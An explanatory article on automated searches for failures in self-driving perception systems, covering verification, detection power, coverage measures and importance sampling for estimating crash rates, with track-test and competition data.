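# Automated search for failures in learned perception systems: what it can verify and whether its findings hold in deployment

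## What it means to search for failures of a perception system

A learned perception system is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian 20 metres ahead". Driver-assistance systems, robotaxis and drones depend on such models. These models fail rarely and in ways that engineers struggle to list in advance, so many teams run a second program to find inputs that cause failures. Most of these searches run in simulation.

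In a self-driving car, perception is one stage of a loop. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement. The perception system estimates where the car is relative to other vehicles and pedestrians, a path planner turns that estimate into a short-term plan, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. These commands move the car, which changes what the sensors pick up next. A test that includes this feedback is called a closed-loop test.

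*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) treats perception as a form of measurement, with an associated uncertainty. The comparison is useful but limited, because the maker of a pedestrian detector cannot define a pedestrian as exactly as a thermometer maker can define temperature.

### No written definition of a pedestrian

Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers write a complete specification of what each piece of software must do and then check the software against it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what such a specification could contain for recognising a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair and a child in a dinosaur costume both count as pedestrians, but nobody uses a rule to decide this. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules only partly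 capture human categories like this one, and that examples are needed for the rest.

Developers therefore train the detector on examples, but these do not amount to a specification, which would cover every input of a stated kind, including those nobody has seen. A training set covers only its own members and may not represent other inputs. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, call the training data the de facto requirements, and ask what happens when a moderately rare case is missing from it. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones, and found that about half of each group becomes unusable without a specification. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) still lists the lack of a well-defined specification among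 the obstacles to formal safety guarantees. Reading the model itself doesn't help much either, because even AlexNet, an early image classifier that is small by current standards, has 60 million parameters.

A tester can avoid having to define "pedestrian" by placing a mannequin on a test track or a human figure in a simulated street. The tester already knows what the system should detect, and can count it as a failure if the car hits the figure. However, each test result applies only to the scene tested.

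### The terms, in one example

Some cars use a forward camera to brake automatically when someone steps into their path. A team testing such a car wants to know how well this works in fog, in low sun and when pedestrians wear different clothes.

The *system under test* is whatever the team is trying to make fail, which may be the camera's detector alone or the whole car with its planner and brakes. The *specification* is a checkable statement of what that system must do. For the whole car, "stop without touching the pedestrian" is enough. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, sets a similar "no contact" requirement in its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. NHTSA refused carmakers' requests to allow contact at up to 10 km/h or to accept something like five runs without contact out of seven. However, Harris, Cheatum and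 Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, describe carmakers as uncertain whether, when and in what form the rule will take effect.

The *oracle* is whatever determines whether a result counts as a failure. On a track, it might be a camera on the roof that records whether the car struck the dummy. In a simulator, it might be a line of code that checks whether two shapes overlap.

The *search space* is the set of scenes the search can produce. In this example, it is every combination of fog density, sun angle and outfit that the team has built. If nobody has modelled a pedestrian on crutches, the search cannot find a failure involving one. The US rule also has a search space. In one of its scenarios, NHTSA has an adult mannequin cross from the right at 5 km/h while the car approaches at any speed from 10 to 60 km/h, by day or in the dark, with low or high beams. NHTSA does not vary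 fog or clothing.

*Operating conditions* are the situations the deployed car encounters and how often it encounters them. Dense fog might make up a tenth of the search space but occur on one drive in a thousand. Rare conditions can still account for much of the harm. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from a US road-safety institute, reports that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has almost no effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. ETSC's *New tests show AEB systems need to work better*, from a European road-safety council, describes a similar drop in reliability in fog and rain.

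A *component failure* is a wrong output of the perception model alone, as when the detector misses the pedestrian in a frame. A *system failure* is a violation by the whole machine, as when the car hits the pedestrian, and either kind of failure can happen without the other.

Missed detections and collisions do not always occur together. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, reports track tests in which four recent cars were driven at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road. With the dummy in ordinary clothes at night, the Toyota Camry stopped in time in all five runs, with 1.44 metres to spare in the tightest. If its camera takes 30 frames a second, the car covers 37 centimetres between frames. If each missed frame also delays braking by one frame, the car could have missed three at the critical moment in that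 run and still stopped in time, but a fourth would have made it hit the dummy. By day, the Tesla Model 3 gave a collision warning in all five runs, with the dummy still at least 24 metres away, but it never applied its automatic brakes and hit the dummy twice at about 26 km/h. Some part of the car's system had evidently detected the dummy, so the fault presumably lay in a later stage.

Engineers write requirements for both the perception component and the whole car. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a component example that requires the detector to identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety argument for a pedestrian-braking system, requires the learned recogniser to perform satisfactorily on normal input and to reject input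 unlike its training data, so that the car does not brake for objects that are not there. Connecting such component requirements to the safety of the car is harder. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that safety arguments for perception components lacked this connection. The gap matters for failure search because a search program can find many detector failures that never change what the car does.

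### Why nobody can test every scene

Ten settings each for fog, sun and clothing make 1,000 scenes, which a simulator can run in under three hours at ten seconds per scene. But the team will also want to vary other parameters, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and height, the wetness of the road and the parked cars. Each new parameter with ten settings multiplies the number of scenes by ten, so ten parameters give ten billion scenes. At the same speed, testing a single version of the software on all of them would take more than 3,000 years on one machine, or about three years on a thousand machines. Ten settings per parameter can also be too coarse to catch a failure that occurs only when the sun is within a degree or two of a particular angle.

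The factors interact, so it isn't enough to vary one at a time from a fixed baseline, which would take only 91 tests. IIHS drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards a dummy in four outfits under three levels of road lighting. The table shows the average speed reduction on low beams for the two cars that performed poorly.

| Car and road lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
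|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Street lighting largely fixed the Mazda's failures when the dummy wore black, but more light made its performance slightly worse when the dummy wore white. A tester who varied only the light and kept the dummy in black would miss this. The pattern did not hold across cars either, since the third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one. AAA found that the effect of road workers' high-visibility clothing also varied by car. At night, the clothing reduced the Honda Accord's successes from two in five runs to none, but increased the Chevrolet Malibu's from one to three.

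NHTSA concedes that its standard cannot efficiently test all the variability of the real world. One alternative is to test the system by driving it on real roads until there is enough evidence.

Showing that fatal crashes are rare by test driving alone takes a very large number of miles. If a car has a fatal crash with probability F in any given mile, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, a fleet must drive without a fatal crash until that chance falls to 5%, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), or roughly 3/F. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and gets 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it,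 requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Koopman and Wagner did a similar calculation for New York's taxis, which had one death or serious injury per 134 million miles, and got about 401 million miles without either.

These distances looked out of reach in 2016 but no longer do. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the robotaxi company's total above 200 million miles, and a month later *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported 271 million. That is plenty for measuring injury rates, because injuries are far more common than deaths, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers.

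However, mileage remains a poor way to find failures. The miles accumulate after release, on roads shared with the public. The formula also holds only for a system that stays the same, and a retrained detector is strictly speaking a new system. Dividing the miles into subsets also quickly leaves little evidence for each one. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 68% fewer crashes overall, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. Narrower conditions, such as reflective strips in fog under a low sun, may have come up only a handful of times, or never.

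### What automation adds

A search program is useful partly because simulated tests can run in parallel around the clock without hurting anyone. Repeatability is another reason, and it matters more than one might expect. When AAA ran the Malibu at the same dummy in the same clothes five times in one night-time condition, the car stopped in time once and hit the dummy at speeds from 11 to 39 km/h in the other four runs. A simulator can replay a scene exactly, so an engineer can change one thing and see the effect.

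Automated search may also find failures that engineers would not think to test for. A list of hazards based on human intuition would probably leave out reflective strips, for example, because they are meant to make people easier to see. Koopman and Wagner warn that people's sense of two things being "almost the same" does not reliably predict how a learned model will respond. But people still choose the search parameters, so a program can find an unexpected combination of fog, sun and clothing but cannot test crutches unless someone has included them. Failures found in simulated fog also may not recur on a real road, because the simulation is only a model of fog.

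*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) roughly distinguishes four terms that are easy to confuse. Verification is proving that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation is making sure that it does its intended job where people will use it. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every input in a stated set. Falsification is the search for an input that violates the specification.

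Formal verification of the braking camera would require a proof that covers every combination of fog density, sun angle and pedestrian clothing. Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions of parameters generally too large for such proofs, which leaves testing the system from the outside. Falsification needs only one scene in which the car hits the pedestrian, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety than a proof. When failures are rare, finding one by drawing scenes at random can take impractically long. Most search programs therefore score each test by how close it came to failing, such as the gap between bumper and pedestrian, and use the scores to choose the next test.

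### Where the practice came from

The oldest related method is fuzzing, in which testers feed a program large amounts of random or malformed input and watch for crashes. Koopman and Wagner describe their own work on robots as a targeted form of fuzzing. They report on a project that fed autonomous vehicles corrupted sensor data, impossible numbers and clock readings that ran backwards. They write that such tests commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed. Most of the examples they list are ordinary software bugs, such as arrays that were too small, rather than recognition errors.

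Control engineers contributed the checkable specification. They write requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time, and software such as the Matlab toolbox S-TaLiRo then looks for a simulated run that violates them. In aircraft collision avoidance, one of the main applications that Corso and colleagues survey, one such requirement is that two aircraft are never both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. To find a violation, the search may use any disturbance that the simulated environment can apply to the aircraft.

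This work did not address learned vision until adversarial examples appeared. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it, for example by failing to recognise a bus. The early searches changed pixels and tested the network alone. Tuncali and colleagues doubted that such attacks would have the same effect on a whole car, because closed-loop systems can tolerate errors. Their add-on to S-TaLiRo instead varies features of the scene, such as light, colour and the paths of other road users, and runs a simulated car through each scene to see whether it crashes.

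## What a found failure proves and what an empty search proves

Let X be the search space for a braking car, and let φ(x) mean that the system meets its specification in scene x. The claim to be tested is that φ(x) holds for every x in X. One scene in which the car hits a pedestrian disproves this claim, however many other scenes the car passes. A million passes establish φ only for the million scenes tested. Proving the claim by testing would require testing every scene in X, which is impossible when scenes vary in continuous quantities such as the angle of the sun.

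This asymmetry applies to statements that something bad never happens. Corso and colleagues point out that it doesn't extend to statements that something good eventually happens, because a car that has not yet reached its destination may still get there. Engineers can make such a statement refutable by adding a deadline, so that one run can refute the claim that the car will come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds.

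Some counterexamples are valid but useless. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) note in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* that "do not crash" is trivial to violate, since a slow car can cut in too close for anyone to avoid it. Similarly, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so braking alone cannot prevent it from hitting a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead. The scene violates the specification, but it would do so even if the car's perception were perfect.

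Chou and colleagues avoid such scenes by computing the set of states from which some controller could keep the car safe, whatever the other traffic does within stated limits. They start their tests at the edge of that set, where staying safe is hard but usually possible. Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese (2021), in *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge*, use the stopping-distance calculation directly. When their search proposes a scenario in which even full braking would end in a collision, they replace it with the nearest one in which the car starts out safe.

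A counterexample that passes this filter proves that one version of the software violates the specification in one simulated scene. It does not indicate how often the failure will occur on the road.

### What a neural-network verifier proves

Formal verification attempts what passing tests cannot do, which is to prove that φ holds throughout X. For image classifiers, X is usually a small region around one photograph. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the property out. Take a photograph x₀ with correct label y, and let f_i(x) be the network's score for label i on image x. The region B(x₀, ε) contains every image in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε. The verifier tries to prove that

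f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every wrong label i and every x in B(x₀, ε),

or in words, that the correct label always gets the highest score. A typical ε is 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

The proof works by bounding the correct label's lead. Suppose two pixel values a and b can each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the lead is 2a − b. The smallest possible lead is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is positive, so one calculation rules out a failure for infinitely many images. In a real network, the verifier carries such bounds through every layer, and they get looser along the way. Simple interval arithmetic puts a − a between −0.2 and 0.2, even though it is always zero. If the final bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

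Researchers compare these tools every year at VNN-COMP, a competition in which each task consists of a network, an input region, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams submitted tools and the main track had 16 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 24 sets and 13 competing tools in the main track. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table gives its results on six sets that involve images.

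| Network | What may vary | Tasks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 photo classifier, 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters each | Every pixel, by 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | Pixels, within set bounds | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Every pixel, by five different amounts | 45 | 0 | 36 |
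| MetaRoom indoor object classifiers | Camera position or angle, very slightly | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Distance estimator on generated pictures of a vehicle | Distance and four picture settings | 21 | 8 | 12 |

The VGG16 result supersedes the 2021 judgement by Corso and colleagues that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for proofs. Parameter count is no longer a good guide to difficulty, since the winner could not settle 77 of the transformer tasks on networks about 2,000 times smaller. Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. The 2026 competition included classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two were built to withstand changes of 8/255. The better one labelled 57% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label both correct and stable for only 35%.

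However, none of these regions comes close to capturing the meaning of "pedestrian". If a person in a dark coat is photographed in front of a white wall and then moved sideways by one pixel, pixels along the edge of the coat switch from nearly white to nearly black, a change of perhaps 200 brightness steps where the proof allows one. The new picture falls outside the region, although a person would see no difference. A region large enough to let every pixel change by 200 steps would include pictures with nobody in them, and a network that provably answered "pedestrian" to every picture in it would be faulty. Engineers want the set of every image of every pedestrian, which Salay and Czarnecki argued nobody can write down.

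Regions based on physical changes are easier to interpret, but so far they are tiny. The MetaRoom tasks involve camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 40 km/h covers in about a millionth of a second. In the more ambitious approach in the last row of the table, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, a second estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree across a small range of settings. This is much closer to what an engineer wants to know, but the proof covers only images that the first network can generate, which are at most 64 pixels wide.

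Even a complete proof about the detector would not establish how the car behaves. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, consider it inadequate to verify a network in isolation when its outputs affect its later inputs and the specification concerns the whole system. Some methods prove properties of the whole system by determining whether it can ever reach an unsafe state. They need a model of how the system moves, and no algorithm can determine this for every system, so in practice they work only for relatively simple ones.

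Verifiers also have bugs. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while behaving correctly nearby, then ran four well-known verifiers on the networks. Three of the four reported proofs of properties for which the team already had counterexamples. In one case, a shared software library made a wrong assumption about how averaging layers work. A 2023 version of the verifier Marabou reported proofs of 19 out of 20 false properties of small vision transformers. Marabou's claimed perfect score on the transformer tasks in that year's verifier competition also turned out to be unsound.

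In 2026 another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks in the table, compared with 123 for the overall winner. It received full marks because the rules accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a counterexample, and the designers had already removed tasks whose counterexamples were easy to find. ACT's proofs may well be correct, but the scoring doesn't verify them. A counterexample is far easier to check than a proof, because the organisers only have to run the network on it once.

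### How much an empty search counts

For a whole car in realistic scenes, search is usually the only option, and sometimes it finds nothing. An empty search doesn't prove that the system is safe, but it is some evidence, and a year-long search should count for more than a ten-minute one. Corso and colleagues write that confidence in the system's safety increases with further sampling if no failures appear. How much it should increase depends on detection power, the probability that the search finds a failure of a given kind if one exists.

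Let p be the probability, before the search, that such a failure exists, and let d be the detection power. If the failure exists, the search comes back empty with probability 1 − d. If it doesn't, the search always comes back empty, assuming that the team weeds out false alarms. Bayes' rule then gives

P(failure exists, given an empty search) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose the team starts at p = 0.5. An empty search with a power of 0.9 lowers the probability to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. An empty search with a power of 0.3 lowers it only to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 0.41, so the team has learned very little. The result also depends on the starting probability. A team that is 90% sure its new detector has some weakness in fog should still put the probability at about 0.47 after an empty search with a power of 0.9.

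Repetition helps if the searches are independent. Each empty search multiplies the odds that a failure exists by 1 − d, where d is the search's power, so seven empty searches with a power of 0.3 lower the odds slightly more than one with a power of 0.9. Seven runs of the same program in the same simulator are not independent, because whatever made the first run miss a failure will probably make the others miss it too.

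A team could pick p to get the answer it wants, because p is partly a matter of opinion. It has less freedom with d, at least for random testing, where d follows from the size of the failure. If failing scenes make up a fraction q of the scenes that the tester draws from, then n tests find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1 in 10,000, a thousand tests have a power of about 0.10, and reaching 0.9 takes about 23,000. Guided search has no such simple formula, because its chances depend on whether near misses lead towards the failure, so its power has to be measured.

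### Measuring detection power

One way to estimate d is to plant faults and count how many the search finds. A team could alter the braking car's detector so that it misses every pedestrian when the sun is within two degrees of a certain angle, or retrain it without any pictures of reflective jackets. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the estimate of d is 0.9. With only 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99, and at its lower end the probability of 0.09 in the example above becomes 0.24.

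The estimate is only useful if the planted faults resemble natural ones. In the verification competition, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple looks for counterexamples by following the slope of the network's output, which is the standard method of attack. On one set of image classifiers, it found counterexamples in 126 tasks, while the best tools found them in 127. On a set of 60 tasks based on the work of Zhou and colleagues, it found none, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45. The designers of those tasks, who belong to the α,β-CROWN team, built them to defeat the standard attack, so neither score fairly represents how the tools would do on natural faults. But the contrast shows that a search's detection power can be near 1 for one kind of failure and near 0 for another.

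Another method is to compare different searches of the same system. On the traffic-sign tasks, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36, a tool called Vibecheck in 22 and another called PyRAT in one. Since at least 36 tasks had a counterexample, Vibecheck's power on them was at most 61% and PyRAT's at most 3%. An engineer who had used only PyRAT might have thought the classifiers had almost no failures.

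A team can also compare two searches to estimate how many failures both missed, as ecologists do to count fish. Suppose one search finds 40 distinct failures, another finds 30, and 20 are found by both. The first search found 20 of the second's 30, which suggests that its power is about two thirds. Its 40 failures would then be about two thirds of the total, or about 60 failures in all. Together the searches found 50, so about 10 remain. The estimate again assumes that the searches are independent. If some failures are easy for any search to find, the two lists will overlap too much, and the team will overestimate the power of its searches.

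Neither method helps with failures outside the search space, such as those involving the unmodelled pedestrian on crutches, or with failures the oracle doesn't register. For example, an oracle that checks only for contact with a pedestrian will pass a car that brakes hard for a shadow. In both cases d is zero, so the formula returns p unchanged however long the search runs.

An empty search can be considerably weaker evidence when failures may lie outside the search space. Suppose the team thinks that a failure, if there is one, is equally likely to lie inside or outside the space. A search with a power of 0.9 inside the space then has an overall power of 0.45, and an empty result lowers the probability that a failure exists from 0.5 to 0.35 instead of 0.09.

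### Coverage as a substitute for power

Since power is hard to measure, testers also use coverage, a measure of how thoroughly the tests have explored the possibilities. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball in the search space that contains no test. Dispersion is directly linked to power because, if every scene lies within a distance r of some test, any failing region that can hold a ball of radius r must contain a test. The search is therefore certain to find such a region, but it may miss smaller ones.

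The number of tests required can be impractical. If the distance between two scenes is the largest difference in any one parameter, as a share of that parameter's range, then having a tested scene within 5% of every possible scene takes ten settings per parameter. With ten parameters, that is the same grid of ten billion scenes as before. Corso and colleagues also warn that dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions.

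Another approach is to measure coverage inside the network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapts the idea of code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, from ordinary software testing. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because the same few lines of code process every image. In most of the networks tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code. The paper instead proposes neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The same single input covered less than 10% of the neurons.

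DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same job and gradually alters an input to make them disagree and to activate more neurons. It treats disagreement as a sign of error, since at least one of the networks is probably wrong. In one case, darkening a road scene made a steering network turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left. The program found thousands of such errors in 15 networks, on average about one a second on a laptop, and its inputs activated 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random ones.

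These results don't show that coverage is a good guide to finding faults, because the program was also searching directly for disagreements. Pei and colleagues write that high neuron coverage alone "may not induce many erroneous behaviors", and their example shows one reason. A hypothetical network that tells faces from cars misclassifies a clown because the picture activates both a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron. A photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would together cover both neurons without producing the combination that causes the failure. A thousand neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and neuron coverage can reach 100% after a handful of them.

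Later researchers tried to fix this with finer measures. One measure in *DeepGauge*, for example, counts the neurons that tests push outside the range of values seen in training. An early review, *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), was favourable and suggested that this count could roughly capture unusual cases. According to *RobOT* (2021), several testing tools, including DeepHunter and ADAPT, used the finer measures as a guide. But *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which proposes a competing method, states that high coverage does not indicate effective testing, and cites earlier work that doubted whether raising neuron coverage was a meaningful goal.

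The best remaining argument for neuron coverage is that it makes the tests more varied. Pei and colleagues point out that a search for disagreements alone may keep finding the same underlying fault in different forms, and that rewarding newly activated neurons steers the search towards different inputs. Very low coverage is also a useful sign that the tests have left most of the network idle. But a coverage of 95% cannot be used as d in Bayes' rule, because d is the probability of finding a failure and coverage is the proportion of neurons the tests activated.

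## Estimating a failure rate from a search that looks for trouble

The share of tests that fail during a search does not measure how often a self-driving car will fail on the road, because a good search spends most of its time on conditions that cause trouble. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), a simulated self-driving car crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 tests when a search program steered the traffic around it. In ordinary simulated traffic, the same car crashed in 1.6 of every 10 million tests. A more aggressive search would raise the first rate even if the car stayed the same.

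### Weighting failures by how often they would occur

The standard correction is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in operation and q(x) the probability that the search tries it. Let fail(x) be 1 if the car fails in scene x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate in operation is then

μ = Σ p(x) fail(x),

where the sum runs over all scenes. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, as long as q(x) is not zero:

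μ = Σ q(x) × fail(x) × p(x)/q(x).

This second sum is the average of fail(x) × p(x)/q(x) over scenes that the search draws. A team can therefore run n tests from the search and estimate the rate as

(1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

so that each failing test counts as p/q of a failure instead of a whole one.

Suppose that fog occurs on one drive in a thousand (p = 0.001) and that the search puts it in one test in ten (q = 0.1). Of 1,000 tests, 20 fail, all in fog, so the raw failure rate is 2%. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, so the estimated rate is 20 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or one failure in 5,000 drives. The same figure follows from the failure rate in fog, since about 100 of the tests had fog and about a fifth of those failed, and a fifth of one in a thousand is 0.0002. The calculation assumes that the search includes light and dense fog in the same proportions as real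 drives do. If it includes dense fog more often, the team has to calculate a weight for each scene.

Sampling drives at random would be much less efficient. A thousand random drives would include about one foggy one, and the team would need about 100,000 to expect 20 failures. The team can also reuse its results in other cities. Where one drive in a hundred is foggy, the same 20 failures give a rate of 0.002. But the estimate is proportional to p, so if fog is twice as common as the team thinks, the true rate is twice the estimate.

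Many searches do not have a usable q. If a program repeatedly makes small changes to the most dangerous scene found so far, it is hard to calculate how likely it was to reach a particular scene. The team then can't turn its list of failures into a failure rate. Adaptive stress testing uses the probabilities of events to look for likely failures, but does not add those probabilities up to estimate a rate.

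### Failures in conditions the search never tries

Suppose the car also has trouble with sun glare. Glare occurs on one drive in a hundred (p = 0.01) and makes the car fail on 5% of those drives, which adds 0.0005 to the failure rate. The true rate is therefore 0.0007, but the search never samples scenes with glare (q(x) = 0), so the estimate stays at 0.0002. Feng and colleagues point out that importance sampling is guaranteed to be right on average if q(x) is above zero for every scene that can occur and cause a crash.

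The test results don't reveal the error, because the same 1,000 tests would have given the same 20 failures if the car had handled glare perfectly. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00011 to 0.00029, which excludes the true rate, and running more tests would only narrow it around the wrong value. If the team knows that it left out glare, it can assume that the car always fails in glare and put the rate at no more than 0.0102. This bound is about 50 times the estimate, and it doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought of.

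Drawing some of the tests from the operating conditions makes the estimate right on average, but a single estimate will usually still be wrong. If a tenth of the tests come from those conditions, glare appears in about one test in a thousand, so q is no longer zero. A run of 1,000 tests still has about a 95% chance of including no glare failure, which leaves the estimate near 0.0002. Most of the remaining runs include exactly one, and its weight of 0.01/0.001 = 10 raises the estimate to about 0.0102. The estimates average 0.0007, the true rate, but most teams that tried this would estimate a failure rate less than a third of that.

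### Perception errors in a braking test

The same problem is much larger when a crash requires a long run of perception errors. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 1% of images and causes a crash only if it misses the obstacle in 20 consecutive images, or one second of driving. If the misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) used importance sampling to estimate such a probability for a simulated braking car.

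The simulation replaced the detector with a perception error model, because simulated images look too unlike real ones. This small model takes a few facts about an object, such as its distance and how much of it is hidden, and gives the probability that the real detector would find it. Its training data recorded whether a YOLOv3 detector found each of 37,498 objects in KITTI, a set of real traffic photographs. At each time step, the simulator uses the model's probability to decide at random whether the car detects the vehicle ahead.

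Other teams have built such models for radar and lidar, and some of the models account for weather. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) replaced two lidar detectors with models of this kind and cut computing time by a factor of 20. Most perception error models, including both of these, start from the objects that are present and predict whether the detector will find them, so they cannot produce a false detection, such as a phantom pedestrian that makes the car brake in front of a lorry.

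In the test by Innes and Ramamoorthy, the car follows 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h, and the car in front brakes abruptly. A run counts as a crash if the measured gap falls below 2 metres. The search starts with detection probabilities close to those of the error model. In each of ten rounds, it runs 100 simulations, picks out the most dangerous ones and adjusts the probabilities to make similar runs more common. It then uses another 100 runs to estimate the crash rate. The table compares the result with those of two simpler methods.

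| How the simulated detector behaves | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the error model predicts | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the car ahead half the time | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Finds the car ahead half the time | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| As the adaptive search has learned | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The half-the-time method caused the largest share of crashes, but its estimate was 33 orders of magnitude below the adaptive search's. It can produce any sequence of hits and misses, so its estimate is correct on average in theory. But it makes the detector fail at every distance, while in more likely crashes the detector works well until the cars get close. Its typical crash was about 10⁶⁹ times less likely under the error model than a typical crash from the adaptive search. The far worse estimate also looked more precise, with a standard error of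 about 18% of the estimate, against 76% for the adaptive search.

Nobody can check the adaptive estimate directly, because the crash is too rare to observe without adaptive sampling. Three ways of scoring how dangerous a run was gave estimates between 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three used the same error model and could have missed the same failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that a separate safety certificate can be added after sampling to guard against an estimate that is too low or too high. They cite a 2021 method by Arief and colleagues for simulating rare events in black-box systems.

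A certificate of that kind would not correct the error model, which is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Once the listed facts about the car ahead are fixed, the model treats a miss at one time step as independent of misses at the others. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the real detector is probably also affected by weather, time of day and reflections, which the KITTI labels leave out. These conditions last for seconds or hours, so real misses are likely to occur in consecutive time steps. If glare blinded the detector throughout the critical second in one run in a million, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, about 200 million times the estimate. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ therefore applies to the error model and is little guide to how often the real camera would cause a crash.

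### Training traffic to cause crashes

Feng and colleagues had a known rate to compare with, which the braking study lacked. They varied the behaviour of other drivers rather than the errors of a camera. Most of the surrounding vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. At chosen moments, a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle in the most critical position will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. The team knows each move's natural probability and its probability under the network, so it can multiply the ratios of the first to the second along a run to get the run's weight.

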